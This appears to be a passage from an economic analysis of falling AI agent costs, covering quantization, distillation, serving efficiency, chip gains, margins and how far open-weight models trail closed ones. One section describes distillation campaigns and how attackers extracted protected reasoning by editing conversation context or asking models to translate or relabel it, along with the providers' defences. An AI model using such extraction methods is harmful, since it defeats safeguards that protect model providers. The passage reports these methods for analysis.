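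Most of the saving from sparse models may already be in today's prices. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, used 5.5% of its parameters for each token, and V4-Pro uses 3.1%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 3.2% in 2025, and Kimi K3 uses 3.7%. Switching from dense to sparse models lowers the price only once, but a trend line fitted across the switch extends that fall into every future year.

### Storing the model in fewer bits

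Developers usually train with 16 or 32 bits for each parameter. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits, either during or after training, so the model takes up less memory and less data has to move to the processors. The table below shows the effect for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, needed to hold the parameters alone, without room for session records.

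| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |

The 4-bit row is slightly too low for the real model because each group of 32 parameters also shares an 8-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per parameter. The format uses a scale because four bits can distinguish only 16 values. If the scale is 1/128, for example, a parameter of 0.021 is divided by the scale to give 2.69, which is rounded to 3, the nearest value in the format. When the chip uses the parameter, it multiplies 3 by the scale and gets 0.0234.

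Some parts of the model also stay at higher precision. According to *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, the Hugging Face page for a converted version of the model, only the routed experts use 4 bits. At 4.25 bits per parameter, they take up 1.45 terabytes. If the other 55 billion parameters use 16 bits, they add 0.11 terabytes, for a total of 1.56 terabytes, which requires 12 chips instead of 40.

Memory traffic falls less when the server runs only one session. More than half of the parameters used for each token are still at 16 bits, so traffic per token falls by only a third, from 208 gigabytes to about 137. With hundreds of sessions at once, the experts account for most of the traffic, and the saving is close to the full 3.6-fold reduction in size.

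Rounding a model's parameters after training can make it perform worse. In quantization-aware training, the developer rounds them during training. At each step, the model computes its output with rounded parameters, and the training program applies its corrections to a more precise copy. The parameters gradually reach values that still work after rounding. DeepSeek trained the V4 experts this way at 4 bits, and Moonshot did the same for Kimi K3. Benchmark scores for models released in this form should already include any loss from rounding.

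Anyone can also quantize an open-weight model after its release. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used public 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 because the full versions did not fit on its chips. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts of Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits, so the model fits on a single server with eight H200s. Only the developer can quantize a closed model, and customers benefit only if the developer cuts the price.

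The original model's benchmark scores no longer apply to these later conversions, so whoever runs the converted model has to test it again. The test should include long tasks, because small losses in accuracy compound over many steps. If quantization lowered an agent's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98.5%, the change would be hard to detect on a short exam. But on a 100-step task where any mistake causes failure, the success rate would fall from 37% to 22%.

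Quantization also cannot keep cutting costs for long. Going from 16 bits to 1 shrinks a model 16-fold at most, which would account for 13 months of falling prices if they fell 13-fold a year. Developers have already gone from 16 bits to 4, which is half of that progress in halvings. Even if going from 4 bits to 2.5 cut the whole cost in proportion, it would account for only about two more months.

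Fewer bits do not always mean faster arithmetic, either. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers at the same peak speed as 8-bit by 8-bit numbers, although future chips could be a third more efficient. Older hardware may gain even less. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on AMD chips that have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, where unpacking the weights and handling their scales during the computation takes up part of the gain. Organizations with small budgets are more likely to use such chips.

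### Getting the same ability from a smaller model

The number of parameters that a given ability requires has no obvious lower limit yet. In "Densing Law of LLMs" (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2025), a Tsinghua University team measured how fast that number falls. For each model, the team estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores, then divided that by the model's actual number of parameters. The result is the model's capability density. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

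The team found that density doubles about every three months, which is a factor of 16 a year, or 11 if doubling takes three and a half months. Taken literally, the three-month rate means that a 4-billion-parameter model would match a 1-trillion-parameter model from two years earlier.

Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model that can run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's general ability index in 24 months. It also lists Gemma 4 26B, which takes up 14 gigabytes and scores 31, and a heavily compressed GLM-4.6, which takes up 110 gigabytes and scores 33. These results support the trend described by the densing law more than its rate, because index points do not convert into parameters.

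Three problems weigh against using 16 as the annual decline factor. Density is measured on popular benchmarks, so leaked questions inflate it, as they do the price trends. The Tsinghua team also develops its own small models, such as the MiniCPM series, so it has an interest in the result. Finally, the definition of density is ambiguous for sparse models because it could use either total or active parameters, which differ 27-fold in Kimi K3.

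Most importantly, density ignores how many tokens a model uses. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash matches V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. Flash has 13 billion active parameters and Pro has 49 billion, so Flash needs roughly a quarter of the arithmetic per token. If Flash uses twice as many tokens as Pro, the total arithmetic falls only 1.9-fold. Flash also trails Pro on the more complex agent tasks and on tests of knowledge. Its developers attribute the knowledge gap to its smaller size.

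For these reasons, the technical factor of 3 a year from Gundlach and colleagues is a better guide to costs, although their earlier post gave factors from 3 to 12, depending on the method. Multiplying the densing law's rate by a separate gain from distillation would count distillation twice, because it is one of the ways developers make small models denser.

### Training a student on a teacher

In distillation, a weaker or cheaper model, called the student, learns to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. Its most detailed form uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token v a probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces

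loss = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

which is zero when the two agree. For three possible tokens, a teacher might give 70%, 20% and 10% and a student 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is then 0.085, and the training program adjusts the student's parameters to lower it.

For V4, DeepSeek used a variant that swaps p and q and applies the formula to text the student has generated. This penalizes the student for choosing tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained one model to imitate them all. Here distillation combined the specialists' skills in one model, which did not have to be smaller than they were.

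Matching probabilities requires the teacher's weights or a service that reveals its full probabilities. An outsider who can only buy a closed model's answers uses a simpler method, which is to collect the answers and train the student to predict them:

loss = −Σ ln q( next token of the teacher's answer )

When a student model is trained only on the teacher's written output, each example shows which token the teacher produced but not whether another was almost as likely. This method needs more examples, but anyone with an account to use the teacher model can collect them.

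In distillation, the teacher's written reasoning matters much more than its final answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared student models trained on a teacher's full solutions to mathematics problems with students trained on the answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% with the full solutions and 6.1% with only the answers. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 44.2% and 10.4%. Part of the drop probably occurs because training on answers alone teaches a student to stop working through problems, so the comparison may exaggerate how much knowledge a student gains from the reasoning.

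In a test closer to the work of research agents, Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. Students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and those trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The teacher scored 88.6%, according to a summary of Anthropic's published results by the software company Vellum, although the test setup may have differed.

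| Model | Score | Failures | Ten such tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.6% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Student, full reasoning | 80.4% | 19.6% | 11% |
| Student, summaries | 71.8% | 28.2% | 4% |

The last column shows the chance of completing ten tasks without a failure if the tasks are independent. The better student gets 91% of the teacher's score, but it would complete such a series little more than a third as often. A single mistake matters less in real projects, because an agent can notice it and try again. But real projects also require planning and judgment over days, which a student may learn less well from recorded answers. V4-Flash's weakness on complex agent tasks is consistent with this, although DeepSeek does not describe it as a student of V4-Pro.

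### What the leading laboratories did to stop it

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. They object when competitors distill their models without permission. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused it of distilling OpenAI's models, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

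In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed a single campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

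US security agencies went further that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Some of its details need caution, because its list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1. In TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, Austin Horng-En Wang of RAND points out that Anthropic's February disclosure coincided with a debate over chip exports to China. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI also linked a campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Large-scale extraction almost certainly took place, but it is much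 less clear how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

The defenses focus on protecting the models' reasoning. A closed model's provider can encrypt the reasoning or show customers only a summary, but the model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. Attackers exploited this by editing the conversation and getting the model to repeat its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the model into reproducing the protected reasoning without breaking the encryption.

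According to its support page, Anthropic now stops new customers from editing the context around a block of reasoning on several models, and it applies this restriction to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. 许 says Anthropic also uses filters that catch requests to translate earlier reasoning or write it out between special labels. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began, and it charges for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. OpenAI's API drops the stored reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, and its filters scan the instructions that models send to outside tools.

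Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much distillation could continue despite these figures, because Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects and OpenAI's test covers only the kinds of attack its testers tried. If a 90% to 99% cut applied evenly to a campaign of 151 million exchanges, 1.5 to 15 million would still get through, and the upper end is close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. Distillers can also switch to a less protected teacher or buy recorded conversations from third parties, which Martindale (2026), in *US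 frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to stop than direct attacks. Hiding the full reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it, since the student that learned from summaries still scored 71.8%.

Restrictions on outsiders copying closed models may slow price declines that depend on such copying, and past price trends include years when copying was easier. But the restrictions do not affect a developer's own cheaper versions. OpenAI itself made GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind the 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond. The restrictions are therefore more likely to delay capable open-weight models than to stop closed models from getting cheaper.

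### When a student's score stands in for its teacher's ability

If a cheap student model matches its teacher's benchmark score, the student's price becomes the new price of the teacher's capability level under the threshold method. This is correct for a narrow job that resembles the benchmark, but it may not be for AI research, because the student may have learned the tested skills without the rest of the teacher's ability.

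Suppose a student model matches its teacher's score after one year at a thirteenth of the price, but a model that can do the teacher's research work at that price arrives six months later. An analyst who looks only at the score calculates that the price falls 13-fold a year and that the organization with $500,000 a year can afford the model after 24 months. If real research ability always reaches a given price six months after the score does, the organization waits 30 months. If the delay instead grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the price of real ability falls 13-fold every 18 months, or 5.5-fold a year, and the organization waits 36 months.

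The same mistake can make the access lag look too short. An open-weight student model that matches a closed model on a few tests appears to give outsiders the closed model's capability on the day it is released, even if the student can't yet run a research project.

The mistake is easier to make on tests where models score near the maximum, because there is little room for differences to appear. In Vellum's figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 8 points below Claude Opus 4.8 and almost level with Anthropic's better student. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Gemini trails Opus by 15 points. On the logit scale that Gundlach and colleagues use for their price regressions, the two gaps are nearly the same size, 0.63 and 0.64. A similar difference between the models therefore appears as fewer points on the easier test, and a buyer who treats 80% as almost 89% will underestimate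 it.

An organization choosing a model for its fleet can reduce the error by testing the student and teacher models on tasks newer than the student, including some that take days. It can then compare their cost-of-pass on those tasks, adding the cost of checking the results.

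## How better serving, newer chips and thinner margins cut the price

Two companies running the same open-weight model on the same number of chips can have costs that differ several-fold. Much of the difference comes from serving, the software and hardware setup that runs a model for many users or agents at once. Serving has improved quickly, chips have improved more steadily, and sellers' profit margins have probably narrowed. Which of the three decline paths is most plausible depends partly on how much longer each of these changes can keep lowering the price.

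### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A server first processes all the input tokens together, a stage called prefill, and stores intermediate results for later use. In the next stage, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's weights for each. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy while its memory is mostly idle, and decoding does the opposite.

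Batching reduces the waste because the server reads the weights once to write the next token for every session in the batch. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

At 4 bits per parameter the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one read takes 0.87 milliseconds. The 1,000 output tokens need 1,000 reads, and the prompt needs one more, for a total of 869 milliseconds however many sessions share them. Each session adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading its own stored context, and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The server can do the arithmetic for one batch's prompts while it reads memory for another batch's answers, so the slower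 of the two activities sets the pace. A batch of B sessions takes

T = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

To turn this into money, suppose the rack rents for $288 an hour ($4 per chip), which is 8 cents a second.

| Sessions in the batch | Time for the batch | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | $0.74 |
| 200 | 0.97 s | 206,000 | $0.39 |
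| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | $0.21 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | $0.12 |
| 1,600 | 2.40 s | 667,000 | $0.12 |

Increasing the batch from 100 sessions to 200 almost halves the cost per session, because twice as many sessions share the same memory reads. Above 869 sessions, the arithmetic takes longer than the reads, so a bigger batch slows every session without lowering its cost.

When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs, the chips reached only 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and each step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. These losses lower the estimate for a fully loaded rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. Because of the fixed delay, a single agent with the rack to itself, writing one token per step, would get at most 200 tokens a second, at a cost of $400 per million tokens.

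### Reusing context, drafting tokens and sharing a rack

Each request from an agent includes the session's history, but a server that has cached the intermediate results from earlier turns only needs to process the new tokens. The coding turn priced earlier at 1.4 cents had 25,000 of its 27,000 input tokens cached. With none cached, it would cost 5.9 cents at GPT-6 Sol's rates.

The stored results take up memory, though. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of context, so a session with 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, so it could hold fewer than 3,000 such sessions alongside the model's weights.

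*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, replayed recordings of the firm's own coding sessions. In the DeepSeek V4 runs, half of all requests had more than 88,000 input tokens, while the median answer had 413. With 384 sessions running, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips got 91% of the context it needed from the chips' fast memory. A server with B200 chips, which have a third less fast memory, got only 73% from it with 196 sessions running, and nearly 20% from slower, cheaper memory.

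Sending a session to the wrong chips raises costs more. In one setup for another model, MiniMax M3, the server found 28.8% of the context in storage when it could have found 96.0%, so it had to process 18 times as much input as necessary.

Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of each read of the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the guesses that come before the first mistake and adds one token of its own. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right and the draft model makes four at a time, an average pass yields

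1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.4 tokens

Epoch AI estimates that the gain from drafting is about threefold for decoding and 1.6- to 2-fold for the whole request, because drafting doesn't improve prefill. The gain is smaller in large batches, where arithmetic is already the limiting factor.

Very large models also have to be split across many chips. Kimi K3, for example, does not fit on a single B200 server. A rack also makes sparse models more efficient to serve, because more tokens can share each read of an expert's weights. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts in each layer for each token, so with 256 sessions the average expert processes fewer than five tokens at a time. If a rack pools 4,000 sessions and spreads the experts over its chips, the average rises to 71. Operators can also run prefill and decoding on separate chips, so that a long new prompt doesn't delay sessions that are already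 generating output.

### What newer chips add

The AgentPerf benchmark from Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. It doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses its target, then searches for the highest number that meets it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the easiest target requires at least 20 tokens a second on 75% of requests and a first token within 10 seconds on 95%. The hardest raises the speed to 180 tokens a second and shortens the limit for the first token to 3 seconds.

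In the first results, from June 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, far outperformed the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. TechDefused reported that a GB300 rack runs 20 times as many agents per megawatt. The per-chip figures quoted from the launch are 57.5 concurrent agents for a GB300 and 1.4 for an H200, a 41-fold gap. These two figures are unconfirmed, because the text of the announcement doesn't include them and the charts change whenever a vendor submits a better configuration. They would fit the 20-fold figure if it also compares the GB300 with the H200, because a GB300 draws about twice as much power.

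Memory explains part of such a gap. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits, and takes up roughly 0.85 terabytes. A standard server with eight H200s has 1.13 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 35 gigabytes per chip for session records. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, which leaves about 276 gigabytes per chip, about eight times as much. Tuning may explain some of the rest, because Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 one and warns that it may have more room for improvement.

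Buyers care about work per dollar, and newer chips cost more. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when running DeepSeek V4 at low load, but fell far behind at high load because it had too little memory. On Qwen3.5, a model about a quarter the size of V4 Pro, the B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as the H100, the H200's predecessor. The gain within a generation is smaller. NVIDIA, which sells both chips, claims that in the best case the GB300 costs 1.5 times less per token than the GB200 on prompts of 128,000 tokens.

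Counting only arithmetic speed misses much of this improvement. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that also covers memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The ratio between the two figures implies that a unit of raw computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This ratio is more useful here than either figure alone, since much of the growth came from buying more chips and so neither figure is a price.

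### Splitting the fall into causes

Gundlach and colleagues split the price decline into cheaper hardware, thinner margins and what they call algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress accounts for the factor of about 3 a year and includes better serving software. They assume that competition keeps open-weight prices close to hardware cost, so if closed-model prices fall faster, they attribute the difference to thinner margins.

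Their tables have enough data to do the calculation for two benchmarks. They list a rate for all good-value models but not for closed ones alone, so the margin factors below are approximate and probably a little low.

| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price decline, all good-value models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Price decline, open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Part from thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
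| Part from cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Part from algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The first row is the product of the last three. On a log scale, algorithms account for 70% of the decline on the science benchmark and 48% on the mathematics benchmark, where margins appear to have mattered much more.

The algorithmic factor of about 3 is less certain than the close match between the two columns suggests. Its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. It also depends on including only good-value models. For all open-weight models, the same calculation gives 0.85 on GPQA Diamond and 1.9 on AIME. A factor below 1 would mean that reaching the same score became more expensive after allowing for hardware.

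The hardware adjustment has two problems, which push the estimate of algorithmic progress in opposite directions. Gundlach's team assume that hardware costs fall 30% a year, but the source they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which means costs fall only 23%. Using 23% raises the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5. But they also count only raw computing. If each unit of computing also did 1.8 times as much work each year as the year before, as Li's figures imply for agents, the algorithmic factor would drop to about 2. That is an extreme case, because Li's figures cover a later year and short exam questions put less strain on memory than agents do.

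Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with an experimental study that held hardware constant and found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025. That is about 1.8-fold a year, which supports the low end of the range better than 3. Anything from 2 to 3.5 looks defensible. An organization buying agents benefits from both cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and how the gains are divided between them doesn't change the open-weight rate of 4.6.

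### Margins, price wars and subsidies

The margin estimate assumes that the hosts' margins stayed constant and that technical improvements came equally fast for open and closed models. If hosts began selling at a loss to win customers, the resulting price cuts would be mistaken for algorithmic progress. If closed laboratories learned to make efficient small models sooner than their open-weight rivals, that technical gain would be mistaken for a thinner margin. The intervals for the two GPQA Diamond rates (2.4 to 11.5 and 2.2 to 9.6) overlap almost completely, so the data for that benchmark are compatible with no change in margins.

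There is some evidence of a price war. Among models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, the price of closed models dropped suddenly, while the price of open-weight models did not. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused the drop, which is reasonable, though they had no good fit for that group of models.

Nobody outside the companies knows their margins. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps 50% of the price of its GPT models after serving costs, and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost, at $4 per million output tokens. The batching example casts some doubt on the guess about Moonshot. At 400,000 tokens a second and the assumed rent, a million output tokens cost 20 cents to serve, a twentieth of Moonshot's price, and Moonshot also charges for input.

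Longer prompts could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's estimates of global capacity imply a cost of about 67 cents with 25,000 tokens of input and $8 with 128,000, if the servers reuse no context. Idle hours and older chips would raise costs further. The same list price could reflect a large markup or poorly used servers, which is a problem for any method that treats open-weight prices as a measure of cost.

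A seller can eliminate its profit margin only once. If a seller with a 50% margin cuts its price to cost, the price halves, which brings the crossing time forward by about three months on the middle path and five on the slow one. Ending a subsidy has the opposite effect. If a company charges 60% of its serving cost and then has to break even, its price rises by two thirds, which delays the crossing by two to four months.

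The published trends may not show such reversals. Gundlach and colleagues excluded prices of zero, which they took to be promotions, and price increases, which mostly happened when cheap hosts stopped offering an old model. These exclusions were sensible for measuring technical progress, but an organization that has built its fleet around an older model could see its bill go up while the price at that capability level keeps falling.

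Token prices moved in different directions in 2026. OpenAI's price for its leading model rose from $30 per million output tokens in April (GPT-5.5) to $50 in September (GPT-6 Astra). The lowest cost of reaching a fixed score fell steeply in Dichter's data, while Zhu's index of the whole market stayed flat. A market-wide price war should have lowered Zhu's index too, so the drop in the lowest cost probably came from a few unusually cheap new models.

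Scarcity may have affected the prices of the most capable models. In May Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to serve them was growing 3.4-fold. It predicted that large models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. The demand estimate is rough because it mixes tokens from models of every size. Still, the first model able to automate research will probably be large, so a shortage could raise its starting price even while prices for older capability levels keep falling. Doubling the starting price would add a delay of three to five months, the same amount of time that eliminating a 50% margin saves.

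### Which savings reach a small organization

A rack costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* uses the term billable utilization for the share of a system's capacity that serves paid traffic. At 25% utilization, each token costs four times as much as at full load. Large providers can keep utilization high because their thousands of customers work at different hours.

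In the batching example, an organization that rented a whole rack for 100 agents would pay 74 cents per million output tokens, about six times the 12 cents it would pay with a full rack. Falling prices would take 8 months to offset that difference on the middle path, or 14 months on the slow one.

Few organizations have to accept this penalty, because they can pay by the token and let the provider fill the rest of the batch with other customers' requests. According to TechDefused, the hosting companies Baseten, DeepInfra and Together AI already serve agents on Blackwell hardware. When several hosts offer the same open-weight model, competition should push them to pass most of the saving on to customers. The seller of a closed model can keep more of it, although OpenAI does pass some on through its 90% discount on cached input.

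An organization that wants to change the model's weights, or that can't send its data to another company, usually needs its own chips instead of renting by the token. Renting by the token also doesn't suit the experiments that research agents run, since a training job for a new model can't share a batch with other customers' requests.

A fleet of agents that works day and night provides a steady load, which helps an organization that does need its own chips. Epoch AI found that a rack reaches its best efficiency at about 130 sessions instead of 869 when the input is 25,000 tokens long, because each session needs much more arithmetic. Reusing stored context removes most of that arithmetic, which raises the number of sessions needed again. A fleet of 1,000 agents could probably keep a rack reasonably busy, but a fleet of 50 could not.

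Small operators don't always need a rack, either. On MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers did more work per dollar than GB200 and GB300 racks, partly because the software directing requests around the rack became a bottleneck. They expect Nvidia to improve that software. The benchmark has also prompted more than 70 proposed changes to free, open-source serving software. A small operator's disadvantage therefore depends heavily on model size, and is greatest for models like Kimi K3 that need several servers just to hold the weights.

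### Savings that can continue and savings that happen once

Most of the serving methods can cut costs only so far. In the batching example, costs stop falling at 869 sessions. A well-run server already reads more than 90% of an agent's context from storage, leaving less than 10% to compute. If guesses are right 80% of the time, speculative decoding averages at most five tokens per pass, however many tokens the draft model guesses.

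However, some of this work starts again with each new model. Artificial Analysis saw serving configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after its release, and Kimi K3 initially ran badly on B200 chips because speculative decoding did not work with the way the software split the model. If new models generally start out poorly tuned, part of the steep early fall in the price of a new capability level will recur, though no single model can repeat it. This is one reason to favor the path that starts fast and then slows.

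Chips and algorithms have no comparable limit in sight. The open-weight rate of 4.6-fold a year, slightly below the slow path's 5-fold, is a fair estimate of how fast they will lower the price once margins stop shrinking. At that rate, the organization with $5 million a year waits 23 months to afford the example fleet, and the one with $500,000 waits 41 months. If a chip shortage kept hardware costs from falling at all, only the algorithmic gain of 3.2-fold a year would remain, and the waits would be 29 and 53 months.

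## When outsiders can first buy or run the capability

The crossing times so far leave out the access lag, which is how long a leading laboratory has a good enough model before outsiders can buy or run one.

### The internal, sale and open dates

Three dates matter for any capability level. The internal date is when a laboratory first has a model at that level working in-house. The sale date is when that laboratory or a rival first sells access to such a model to anyone who pays. The open date is when a developer first publishes the weights of a model at that level.

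Outsiders rarely learn when a developer first had a model internally, so the best public substitute is usually the announcement date. According to Epoch AI's model database, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and began selling it on April 16, 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI must have had the model before announcing it, so its head start was at least that long. Most models go on sale the day their developers announce them, so for those the public record wrongly shows no head start.

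The gap between the sale date and the open date is easier to measure because both are public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the same comparison gave 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The right figure for the access lag is 64 days, since the wait for that level of capability ended when the weights came out.

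However, 64 days understates the wait for levels that open models skipped over. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 was the first closed model to reach that level, around June 9. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still below it in July, when its score only matched closed models from April. Unless some other open model reached 323 in between, anyone who needed an open model at that level had to wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about 148 days after Claude Fable 5.

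### How far open models trailed in 2026

Epoch AI averages over days instead of releases. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index on many resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples.

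The average lag was four months by the 5% rule, and six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The 5% rule is generous, because a model that is probably worse can still pass it. For an organization that wants a model as good as the closed one, six months is the better estimate. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, which was still below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

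The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, borrows a method from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In April 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

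The lag was shorter for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

Several other estimates each cover a single skill. On hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2 4 months behind on short tasks and 7 on long ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on how long a task models can complete, and got a lag of 4.4 months.

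| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May | General index | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability, some tests private | 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short and long tasks | 4 and 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |
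| Mozilla | Trend across models | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General index | 6 |

It isn't clear whether open models are catching up. Their lag in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025. But their general lag, as measured by Epoch AI, has grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

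### Why research agents may have to wait longer

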